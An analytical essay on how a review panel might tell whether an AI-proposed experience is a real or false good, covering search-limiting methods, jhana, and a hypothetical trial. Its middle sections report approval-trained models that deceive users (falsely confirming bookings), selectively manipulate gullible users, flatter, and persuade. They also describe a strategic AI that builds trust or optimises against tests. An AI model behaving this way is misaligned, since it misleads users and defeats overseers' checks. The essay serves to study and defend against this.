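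One reader objected that a value system cannot be wrong about itself. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a bird a bicycle because there is a fact about what the picture shows, but unless morality is objective, there is no such fact to check a person's values against. The reader expected to be indifferent between two truly alien situations rather than rank them at random. Anyone who later came to prefer one would probably have changed their beliefs about it, not their values.

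Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar situations, or can support with deep philosophical reasons, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A random extrapolation seems closer to the value caused by the cosmic ray. Dai also agreed that people apply their values to mental models of a situation, and that these models can fail too. For example, an ineffective charity may exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much a donation helps.

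This reply is enough for the panel. The panel can look for signs of learning in a volunteer, and ask whether her values fit together and whether a very different history would have left her with the opposite preference. It doesn't need to show that her present values are false by some outside standard. The objection has more force against anyone who wants to overrule a stable preference that meets these conditions.

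Another researcher in the discussion thought the analogy was weak. Quick judgments might be horribly wrong in new conditions, but people can also reason explicitly and notice that they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning already works in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. Dai answered that persuasive bad arguments are adversarial examples for reasoning. It helps to check instinct and reflection against each other, but both can err in the same direction, as they may in cults, and Dai doubted that the check would work under strong optimisation. The other researcher agreed on balance.

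A third researcher accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but asked what else the comparison with machine learning added, since the available remedies are so different. Dai said the comparison had made more of the space of possibilities seem dangerous. Dai had previously pictured human judgment as a program with a few rare bugs, but now pictured a small safe region surrounded by bad behaviour.

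People may recognise an adversarial example to their values only after years, or only when a friend points out the mistake. A heroin user who eventually sees what the drug has done was not immune when they first took it. Another reader overlooked this delay when arguing that the problem has no solution if people can never recognise such examples, and that their complete values are immune if they can.

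### Ways to search less

Armstrong proposed several remedies that limit the search. One, suggested by a commenter, is to accept the first candidate that is good enough. Armstrong thought this better than picking the best of a limited number. In the example with a million candidates, the first to pass is false about 1 per cent of the time, however long the AI takes to find it. This works only if the threshold for passing is modest. Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy-tailed errors also applies to an agent that takes any option above a threshold, so the problem returns if the threshold is extremely high.

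Another option is a shorter search, which may sacrifice little value. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10,000 candidates scores about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. With normal error, expected true value rises in the same proportion, so searching a hundredth as many candidates gives up only about a fifth of the gain. If errors are heavy-tailed, the shorter search may avoid a disaster. Its main drawback is that it will probably miss real goods if they are very rare.

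In *quantilisation*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, an AI ranks candidates and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If a random draw gives a false good with probability *f*, the risk is at most *f*/*q*, because even if all the false goods are in the top fraction, they make up no more than that share of it. Under the assumptions of the example, the results are:

| The AI picks at random from | Real good | False good | Neither |
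|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| The top 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| The top 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| The top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The safest choice of *q* depends on how common real and false goods are, which nobody knows. The panel can start with a large fraction, because it can reject a poor candidate and draw again.

All three remedies depend on real goods outnumbering false ones among the candidates that pass. Armstrong's point that hiding harm takes extra machinery is a reason to expect this for siren worlds, but it doesn't apply to a simple pleasure that people overrate. If real and false goods were equally common, the first candidate to pass would be false half the time. An AI trained to please people might produce such a mix, because its proposals would favour whatever people approve of even before any search began. Limiting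 the final choice to a few dozen candidates wouldn't undo that training.

The panel should therefore ask how the AI generated its candidates for the closeness programme, how many it compared, and whether it chose this one for scoring highest or for being the first to pass. The 184 enthusiastic volunteers are much better evidence if the programme was the first of a few thousand candidates to pass than if it scored highest out of a million. The panel could also ask for the 50 highest scorers and pick one at random. With a million candidates and the odds in the example, the random pick would be a false good about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the top scorer.

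## When the AI gains from having its proposal accepted

A wide search can turn up a false good even if nobody was looking for one. The risk is greater if the AI, or whoever runs it, gains when people accept its proposals, because the AI's mistakes will then tend to favour acceptance.

An AI or its company can gain from having a proposal accepted in three different ways. An AI trained on approval may start pleasing people with no aim beyond good ratings. A company may earn money from every hour people spend in the state its AI recommends. Or the AI may have aims of its own that go better if people are dependent on it, distracted or fewer. Any of the three could lead to the closeness programme and the same glowing description of it, but they call for different remedies. Better training might fix the first problem, and charging differently would change the company's incentive, but an AI with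 its own aims would look for a way around both remedies.

### What training on approval teaches

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that already behaved safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal and who rewarded agreement. A booking assistant learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when its booking tool had failed.

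The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users gullible enough to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored the same as before the training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

This kind of harm barely shows in an average. If an AI lowered the well-being of 2 per cent of users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and left the others alone, the average would fall by one point. In the closeness programme, 2 per cent is four volunteers. To find them, the panel would have to read the records of the people who are doing worst.

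Two attempts to correct the training had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but began talking users out of booking. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's test scores, but most of the harm remained. The users in these experiments were language models, so the results show what such training can produce, but not how many real people would reward that behaviour.

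Asking the AI why it made a proposal may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answer. Still, an AI that has drifted into pleasing people could explain its proposal in the same words as one that helps them.

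Real people also reward advisers who take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. On average, the models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

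In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a disapproving one. The flattered group was 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with imagined quarrels, flattery lowered willingness to make amends by 28 and 21 per cent. Yet people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, and many called it objective or fair.

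The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the gap may be the effect of disapproval. But the pattern is a problem for any panel that relies on ratings. An AI trained on ratings could well design a programme in which a volunteer's three partners always agree with her. She might sincerely call that closeness, though her sister might notice that she has become slower to apologise.

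This can happen without anyone intending it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a model update in April 2025 after users complained that it validated them too much. The company later admitted that it had not treated the problem as a reason to delay the launch.

### Companies that profit from attachment

A company can make the same mistake, but it also has a reason not to correct it. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular companion apps as they were in November 2025. A researcher followed a script on each app, from opening an account to cancelling a subscription. Pairs of annotators then searched the recordings for *dark patterns*, which are designs that manipulate people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense.

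They counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps and disagreed on 23 of them. Some were familiar sales tricks, such as a large button for subscribing and a tiny cross for declining. Others used the user's relationship with a character. Three apps gave this relationship a level, which rose with use and unlocked features such as greater intimacy. On Replika, the companion stood in the background of the subscription screen and showed pleasure when the user bought it something.

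De Freitas had already reported that companion apps use emotional pressure when people try to leave. Rauh and colleagues told each app's character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", and the Linky and Replika characters asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. These were single messages, and the audit examined the apps' design without measuring their effects on users. But the replies are more worrying given Kirk and colleagues' finding that warm chatbots leave people sadder when the conversations end.

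Suppose a company runs the closeness programme and charges by the hour. If four volunteers became real friends, they might meet in a kitchen instead and cancel their subscriptions. The company would earn more if the closeness faded overnight and they needed another session to renew it. At £1 an hour, the rise from one hour a day to three increases a volunteer's monthly bill from about £30 to £90. A flat fee would remove the reward for increasing hours, but the company would still want people to keep subscribing.

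### An AI with aims of its own

In 2007 Yudkowsky ended his discussion of superstimuli with an example from Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*. In the story, someone plans to exterminate biological humanity by offering people artificial children who are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones. People accept, and the species is "marketed out of existence".

The plan works because a panel that interviewed the families would find no harm. Each couple chooses freely, loves its child and would recommend the decision to friends. Wanting and liking may rise together without any parent regretting the choice. The damage appears only in the number of human births, which no one would think to ask about in a questionnaire on parenthood. One reader objected that many people want their own family line to continue. Another replied that a manufacturer could scan the parents' features and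 build a child who resembled them.

The plan in Funk's novel needs a schemer who wants humanity gone, but ordinary rivalry could also give people a reason to promote false goods. In 2018, Wei Dai described both the sincere AI that accidentally corrupts its users' values and the AI that is used to corrupt values deliberately. In a world with many AIs, some may serve nobody. Owners of the others will be tempted to use them to shift everyone else's values in ways that benefit the owners, even when the victims lose more than the owners gain. For example, a firm might use its AI to persuade a rival's staff that ambition is shallow and that they could live in perfect contentment at home.

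Dai thought that manipulating people would be easier than protecting them from manipulation. An AI learning to manipulate people can easily check whether they now hold the desired value or act in the desired way, but an AI learning to protect them has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to score that. People could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but they would then lose the conversations through which their values improve.

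Dai saw a second imbalance, between people with simple values and people with complicated ones. Someone who is sure that only one thing matters can tell an AI to spread and protect that view. An AI would find it harder to defend someone who is unsure what matters and wants to stay open to good arguments, because it couldn't just block every change to that person's views. Dai thought AIs might settle such contests by cooperating, but he expected the terms to reflect the balance of power beforehand, which would favour those with simple values.

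Evaluations from 2026 show models misleading people, but not that they have such aims. Characters in the companion apps claimed to have feelings and suggested going out for coffee. In a large study of persuasion, some models' claims were far less accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, while other models' claims were more accurate. A false statement could come from a company's instructions, training on approval, error or the model's own plan, so the panel can't tell from the statement alone which kind of proposer it is dealing with.

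### How far an AI can talk people round

In that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI moved them about 13 points more. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

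The AI was also better at persuading people to donate. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had.

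This gives some support to Dai's view that attack is easier. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 takes 74 minutes, and few people will bother. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but even a speaker who hides nothing can make more claims than people can inspect.

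Covert argument seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

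However, a person deciding whether to join the closeness programme will probably ask the AI about it. They enter the open conversation by choice, so the 21 points are a better guide to their situation than the 1 point. Even so, a view on economic policy is very different from a decision about how to live.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the great persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. However, an AI promoting a false good only has to persuade people until their first session, because the programme itself can then keep them persuaded. These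 findings are therefore less reassuring here than they would be for a belief that had to survive on its own.

Knowing that an adviser is an AI does little to protect people from being swayed by it. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the AI less, but the answer affected their judgment just as much. Knowing the AI's purpose seems more useful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 British policy issues, found that people were harder to persuade when they knew a chatbot intended to persuade them. They were right to discount what it told them, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

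### What a motive does to testimony

Suppose one candidate in ten is a real good and the rest are false, and the panel can't tell them apart by looking. An honest but fallible AI proposes 90 per cent of the real goods and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 100 candidates, it will propose 9 of the 10 real goods and 9 of the 90 false ones. Its proposal therefore raises the chance that a candidate is real from 10 to 50 per cent.

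In general, if *p* is the chance that a candidate is real before anyone proposes it, *a* the share of real goods the AI proposes and *b* the share of false ones, then

P(real | proposed) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and the chance stays at *p*. When an AI gains equally from both kinds of proposal and makes both equally often, the fact that it made a proposal gives the panel no evidence about which kind it is.

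The panel usually won't know whether its AI is honest or strategic. If the two are equally likely, and the strategic one proposes 90 per cent of both real and false goods, then on average the panel will see 90 per cent of the real goods and 50 per cent of the false ones. A proposed good then has about a 17 per cent chance of being real.

| The proposer | Real goods proposed | False goods proposed | Chance that a proposed good is real |
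|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but fallible | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Gains equally from both | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be either of these | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| Gains more from false goods | 30% | 90% | 4% |

In the last row, the AI's recommendation is evidence against the candidate, lowering its chance of being real from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. This could happen if real goods tended to make people more independent and false ones tended to keep them coming back.

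A small doubt about the AI's honesty considerably lowers the chance that a good it proposes is real. That chance is 50 per cent if the panel is certain that the AI is honest, and 36 per cent if the panel is 90 per cent sure. A recommendation is also evidence that the AI is strategic, because a strategic AI recommends 90 candidates in 100 and an honest one recommends 18. If the panel began by thinking the two equally likely, then after one recommendation it should put the chance that the AI is strategic at 83 per cent.

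The formula uses only the pattern of the AI's proposals, not its motive. An AI trained on approval might leave out most real goods because they seem odd at first, and include most false ones because people like them immediately. It would then belong in the last row even if it had no motive to gain anything. Knowing an AI's motive is still useful because it helps the panel guess *a* and *b*, which the panel can rarely measure.

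A good record would normally be a reason to trust an AI's proposals, but a strategic AI can build one. It might propose nine real goods so that people accept the tenth proposal without looking closely. If an honest AI would have made the same nine proposals, the record doesn't distinguish the two. Proposals that go against the AI's apparent interest are better evidence. Suppose it advises volunteers to replace half their sessions with dinners together, without the AI, and they become closer as a result. An AI that wanted their time would have had little reason to give that advice, though it could still be making a small sacrifice to win trust for something larger.

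### A real good from a bad source

A good can be real even if the motive for offering it is bad. A drug company may develop a vaccine only for the money, and the vaccine still prevents the disease. The 18 people Vecchione and colleagues studied used general chatbots for emotional support, often because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. They worried about becoming dependent and about hearing only agreement. But they also got real help, by their own account, such as having somewhere to turn right away and finding words for what they felt, even though the companies had an interest in keeping them engaged.

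A real good can even be the best tool for a strategic AI. Suppose Funk's artificial children were people in every way that matters and loved their parents as any child does. Raising one could be as great a good as it seemed, and biological humanity would still die out. Similarly, an AI that wanted control of a country's power stations might offer a real cure for loneliness in exchange. Testing the cure would not reveal the problem with giving the AI that control, because the cure itself would be sound.

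The panel therefore has to ask separately whether the state is good and whether people should accept it from this proposer on these terms. If the state is good but people should refuse the offer, another team could try to rebuild the closeness programme from a published description, with its own equipment and no connection to the AI. If the new version worked as well, volunteers could use it without relying on the original source. Rebuilding would protect them from a bad supplier, but it would also copy any harm hidden in the design.

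### What to ask about the proposer

To judge who gains if people accept a proposal, the panel can look at how a company earns its money. An AI's aims are harder to establish, but the panel can ask what the AI would gain from acceptance, such as people's time, private information, money or influence over their decisions. The closeness programme, for example, gives the AI a place in the most intimate three hours of each volunteer's day. The panel could ask for a version that four people can run without the AI after a month. If the AI says this is impossible, it should explain why in terms that someone else can check. Even if the programme does need the AI, that doesn't prove a bad motive, since a surgeon also has to be present at every operation.

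The panel can study whether accepting the proposal would make it harder to refuse later without knowing anybody's motives. Companion apps make leaving harder by giving users levels and in-app currency that they lose when they quit. A volunteer who leaves the programme may lose three partners, and by then may have let older friendships lapse. If enough people joined, they could also vote down any attempt to restrict it. One safeguard is to end the programme after six months unless people who have never used it agree to renew it, so that the decision doesn't rest only with those it may have changed. Parenthood and learning to read can't simply be undone either, so a proposal that is hard to reverse isn't necessarily harmful, but the panel has reason to demand better evidence before the programme starts, since later evidence may come too late.

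*Is there evidence from a source other than the proposer?* Suppose the panel starts from the 17 per cent in the table and runs a test that nine in ten real goods and one in ten false ones pass. If the programme passes, the chance that it is real rises to 64 per cent. Passing a second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise it to 94 per cent, just above the 91 per cent that a panel needs when the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. But if the AI helped to design the tests and false goods pass them as often as real ones, the chance stays at 17 per cent however many tests the programme passes.

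Independent judgments of the AI's proposal are hard to secure. A second AI trained on the same kind of approval may share the first one's mistakes, and outside experts may have formed their views by talking to the AI. The panel could limit the AI to a short written statement, with few enough claims to check individually, and hold no open-ended conversations with it. The 184 volunteers' praise is not fully independent either, because the AI designed the sessions that have been shaping their judgment for two months. A volunteer's brother who has never attended a session, and who has noticed that the volunteer now calls their mother more often, is a more independent witness.

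## The tests tried on known cases and combined in one trial

Before relying on its tests for the closeness programme, the panel can try them on cases that most people have already judged. Most people would call cocaine and slot machines false goods, at least for users who can't stop, and would call learning to read and serious music real ones. The last column of the table covers jhana, a form of meditative absorption whose value people dispute. A result marked "false" counts against the case, and one marked "real" counts in its favour.

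| Test | Cocaine | Slot machines | Reading | Serious music | Jhana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting: does the pull outgrow enjoyment or benefit? | False | Undecided | Real | Real | Real |
| Limits: would people choose in advance to have less? | False | False | False (wrong) | Real | Real |
| Substitution: does the experience change if a fact behind it changes? | Undecided | Real (wrong) | Real | Undecided | Undecided |
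| Judges: do almost all who know the alternatives prefer it? | False | Undecided | Real | Undecided | Undecided |
| Learning: have users learned something others can check? | False | False | Real | Real | Undecided |
| Proposer: does whoever offers it gain from acceptance? | False | False | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Nobody has run all six tests on any of these cases, so the entries are judgments about what the tests would probably show. On the four familiar cases, the tests are right 15 times out of 24, undecided seven times and wrong twice. This score overstates their accuracy, because several of the tests came from thinking about drugs and music.

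Reading wrongly fails the limits test because many six-year-olds would happily cut their lessons. People can choose a sensible limit only once they know what they would be giving up, and few adults would pay to read less. Slot machines wrongly pass the substitution test. Most players would soon lose interest if they could win only worthless counters, so their excitement depends on something real, but the test doesn't account for their real losses.

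The wanting test is inconclusive for slot machines because most people play now and then without wanting more, and an average hides the minority who can't stop. The judges split in the same way, and a majority vote would favor the occasional players' view. Judges of music disagree too, since many people who took lessons for years gave up and don't miss it. Music may be good for some people and not for others, which Mill's "almost all" doesn't allow for.

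The substitution test is of little use for a cocaine high or a symphony, because neither depends much on beliefs that researchers could make false. The proposer test gives no clear result for reading or music, because many people have promoted both for their own ends. Churches taught reading to spread scripture, and record companies sell music for money.

Some of the correct verdicts also need careful interpretation. Many cocaine users enjoy the drug and keep their jobs for the first few months, so a short trial might have cleared it. There are no former readers to question, because fluent readers can't go back to seeing print as mere shapes. Only the learning test gets all four cases right, but both of the real goods in the table are skills. The test would wrongly reject a hot bath at the end of a cold day, which is good for people but teaches them nothing.

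### Jhana, or intense pleasure without craving

Jhana is a series of eight meditative states that Buddhists have described for over two thousand years. Chapin writes in *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas* that a meditator enters the first by focusing on a pleasant sensation until it feels good to feel good, and the pleasure builds on itself. The first state is intense bodily bliss, the next three are progressively calmer, and the last four leave little of ordinary experience.

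Practitioners describe jhana as almost the opposite of a cocaine habit. Astral Codex Ten's *Nick Cammarata on Jhana* reports that Cammarata, an AI researcher, finds jhana far better than sex and can enter it at will, yet often forgets that it is an option. Chapin made it the core of his practice for two months, then got bored and now returns to it once or twice a month. Jhana passes the first two tests because of these reports, but so would the imagined device that gives two hours of contentment every evening. The panel can therefore conclude only that jhana is probably not addictive.

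Whether jhana is addictive may depend on how people reach it. One reader of the blog suggested that it isn't addictive because it takes so much effort, though another could enter it in about a second. *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* describes it as a progressive letting go, in which craving falls as the feeling becomes more positive. Chapin points out that people can combine drugs with company, status and other pleasures, whereas someone in jhana is usually doing nothing else. If Chapin is right, a product that combined similar bliss with company, as the closeness programme does, might be addictive. If effort protects people, a device that made jhana easy could remove that protection. Jhourney, a company that runs jhana retreats, is developing a device that would guide users by their brain activity.

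*Manufacturing Bliss*, an article in Asterisk, describes a case of too much jhana. Its reporter reached the first jhana within an hour of practice at a Jhourney retreat. Within two days the state had become overwhelming and was coming on by itself. It mellowed by the following day.

### What brain scans add

In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013), Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues scanned one man with about 6,000 hours of practice. When he entered the second jhana, activity rose in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. That activity fell almost to its resting level in the third jhana and lower still in the fifth. Areas that handle movement, sight and hearing became less active, so he was probably not producing the bliss by rocking his body or replaying happy memories. The researchers conclude that he stimulated his own reward system by mental means alone.

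This sounds like wireheading without an electrode, but the scan can't show whether it was bad for him. Hagerty and colleagues note that music, food and drugs of abuse activate the same system. The scan also couldn't separate the dopamine and opioid pathways, which run close together there, so it doesn't confirm that he had liking without wanting. Meditators report that jhana gets easier with practice, the opposite of tolerance, and that stopping causes no withdrawal. Hagerty and colleagues still advise caution, because the dip in the fifth jhana may be a sign of short-term tolerance, and because a meditation that short-circuited people's desire to study or work towards long-term goals could harm them.

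Newer studies have more participants but leave the same question open. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 experienced meditators. Activity fell in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of which had become more active in the 2013 case, though the two teams measured activity differently. Overall, the activity looked more like patterns that earlier research had linked to attention and less like those linked to fear, stress and social thinking. That would fit either a calm mind or an indifferent one. For comparison, the meditators counted backwards and recalled the past week, neither of which is especially pleasant. Hagerty and colleagues had suggested a better comparison, such as remembering a happy event.

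Members of the same team then trained computer models to use scans to tell the states apart. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of about 66 per cent, modestly better than chance. So the meditators' labels do correspond to something in the brain. This partly answers the seven people in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* who doubted the 21 who said they had experienced jhana.

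*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues, 2025) compared jhana with ordinary mindfulness in ten practitioners. The practitioners said their senses faded more in jhana, but their brains responded more strongly to a vowel that broke a pattern. Jhana evidently doesn't shut out the world completely, but a response to an unexpected vowel is weak evidence that someone in jhana would respond to a friend's bad news.

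### Why the other verdicts on jhana stay open

People who have tried jhana disagree about how good it is. Some of the blog's readers called it life-changing, and others only "kinda nice". It is also unclear who has really tried it. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, a 2019 study of experienced meditators, says that none of them would claim complete mastery. In *I did a jhana meditation retreat in 2024 with Jhourney*, an attendee compares the meditation to a lesser version of a warm bath, and a reader replies that this was clearly not jhana. The reader may be right, but a promoter could dismiss any lukewarm report in the same way.

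The attendee also felt that joy should respond to something real, and that joy summoned by meditation did not. The substitution test can't show whether that is a defect, because the joy doesn't depend on a belief that researchers could make false. As for learning, practitioners often say that jhana frees them from other cravings, but at least one teacher who had taught courses on it was involved in a sex scandal.

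The attendee gave up friends, hobbies and the gym for ten days to go on the retreat. A facilitator said progress takes two hours of practice a day, and one admitted to having no life or hobbies. The attendee was right to leave the question open, because nobody knew what the facilitator's meditation had replaced.

The proposer test is also inconclusive. Asterisk reports that 70 per cent of people at Jhourney's retreats reached jhana, but the figure comes from the company that sells the retreats. Buddhists also disagree about jhana's value. Many teachers in the modern Vipassana movement saw it as a hedonistic distraction, while *A Pleasure Not to Be Feared* defends it as an honest pleasure, unlike pleasures that tempt people to hide the harm they do.

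### Which tests fit which theory

One reader of Astral Codex Ten, a hedonistic utilitarian, suggested that people who can enter jhana may be wrong not to spend much more time in it. Another reader called it worthless to seek bliss while ignoring the suffering of others. The two could agree on every fact about jhana and still disagree about its value, because each test depends on an assumption about what makes a life go well. Readers of this report can drop the tests that don't fit their own view.

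| Test | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Keep, comparing wanting with enjoyment | Keep if only genuine attraction counts | Keep, comparing wanting with what is on the list |
| Limits | Use as a clue to later pleasure | Keep | Use as a clue |
| Substitution | Drop | Keep for people who want the real thing | Keep if friendship or knowledge is on the list |
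| Judges | Keep as evidence of pleasure | Keep | Use as a clue |
| Learning | Keep as a check on ratings | Keep as a check on ratings | Keep, and count knowledge as a benefit |
| Proposer | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The proposer test is compatible with every theory of well-being because it concerns only how far to trust the evidence. People disagree most about the substitution test. A hedonist can ignore the attendee's worry about joy that isn't a response to anything, but an objective list theorist might treat it as the main objection to jhana.

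### What four passes are worth

Suppose one candidate in ten is a real good, and the panel runs four independent tests, each of which passes 90 per cent of real goods and 30 per cent of false ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are real, and about 66 of those pass all four tests. About seven of the 900 false ones also pass all four. A candidate that passes every test therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being real.

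Each pass triples the odds that a candidate is real, so the chance rises from 10 per cent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90. A hedonist who drops the substitution test and can't replace it stops at 75 per cent. Four passes still fall just short of the 91 per cent the panel needs when the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. A fifth test of the same quality would raise the chance to 96 per cent, but the panel would then turn away 41 of the 100 real goods, up from 34. The panel can't just accept a candidate that fails one test, because one that passes three tests and fails the fourth is only 30 per cent likely to be real.

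The calculation also assumes that the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose that one false good in 20 makes its users say whatever sounds healthy, and so passes all four tests. If the other false goods pass each test 26 per cent of the time, the overall pass rate for false goods is still about 30 per cent, and each test looks as good as before. But a candidate that passes all four is only 57 per cent likely to be real. At least one test should therefore not rely on what users say.

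If the AI has optimised its proposal against all four tests, so that false goods pass each one as often as real ones do, 90 per cent of the time, four passes leave the chance that the proposed good is real at 10 per cent. If it has optimised against only two, passing the other two still raises the chance to 50 per cent. The panel should therefore choose some of its tests after the AI has committed to a final version of its proposal.

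### A trial of the closeness programme

This trial is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. It needs new volunteers because the programme may already have changed the first 200. The panel recruits 800 people, divides them into 200 groups of four, and randomly assigns 100 groups to the programme. The other 100 groups spend the same hours together in a pleasant room, without the programme's light, sound and guided attention.

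*Intensive Interventions for Burnout, Stress and Occupational Well-Being* describes a 2016 trial in which researchers randomly assigned 64 women to a six-day meditation retreat or a holiday at the same site. Both groups felt better at the end, so without the holiday group the researchers would have credited the retreat with the effects of a week off. Ten months later, the meditators had kept more of their improvement in stress and depression, a difference that a trial ending after a week would have missed.

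Nobody in the closeness trial pays to take part. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* followed people for a year after a retreat they had chosen and paid for, so they may have expected to improve. The study had no comparison group, and the people who were worst off at the start improved most. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because very bad periods tend to pass.

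The panel publishes its criteria before the first session, because without written criteria it could explain almost any result as a success. For example, people in the programme must see their old friends at least as often as people in the comparison groups do, take no more sick leave, and become better at judging what a friend feels. Mago and colleagues' study shows the value of a written prediction. They had expected the brain's response to odd vowels to weaken in jhana, and when it strengthened, they had to report that they had been wrong.

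**Exposure.** The groups start with one hour a week for a month, then take a two-week break. If nobody has serious trouble stopping, they move to an hour a day for three months. The panel pauses the trial if anyone comes to serious harm.

**Withdrawal.** In a randomised-withdrawal drug trial, everyone first takes the drug, and researchers then randomly switch some patients to a placebo. Here, 50 of the 100 programme groups stop after the three months of daily sessions, and the rest continue. Suppose that old friends had rated their friendships with these volunteers at 60 out of 100 beforehand, and rate them at 70 by the end of the daily sessions. Three months after the sessions stop, the rating could point to different conclusions:

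| Rating after stopping | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 69 | The volunteers learned something that lasts without the programme |
| 60 | The benefit lasts only while the sessions do, as with many medicines |
| 45 | The programme damaged friendships that were sound before |

The panel should compare the groups that stopped with those that continued, since friendships may change for other reasons. Volunteers will notice if the light and sound have gone, so a convincing placebo is unlikely, much as it is in psychedelic trials. This makes friends' reports and work records more useful than the volunteers' own ratings.

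Laukkonen and colleagues list physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships among the parts of flourishing. The trial can report each one separately, so that readers can weight them by their own theory of flourishing. It should also report how the worst-off tenth of volunteers are doing.

**Leavers.** Everyone's results count towards the group the lottery assigned them to, and everyone gets the same payment for a final interview, whether or not they kept attending. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in the programme quit. If well-being rises by 10 points among the 300 who stay and falls by 20 among those who leave, the average gain across all 400 is 2.5 points, rather than the 10 found by counting only those who stayed.

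**Assessors.** The people who score the results have never tried the programme, and they don't get their methods from the AI. Research on jhana rarely has this separation. In Mago and colleagues' study of ten meditators, the meditators' teacher is also a co-author. That would be a serious weakness in a trial of whether the state is good, though it doesn't make the recordings wrong. The assessors only count visits and mark answers, so they don't need to judge what they haven't felt, which Mill might say outsiders can't do. People who know both the programme and close friendship give evidence separately.

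### Measuring long-run well-being outside a trial

Developers could collect some of this evidence while people use an AI. Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to train an optional mode on long-term well-being, suggest using established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They also describe three training signals of increasing cost. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone to tolerate uncertainty. The second uses a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third uses the actual outcomes, once they are known, and favours conversations that people regret less.

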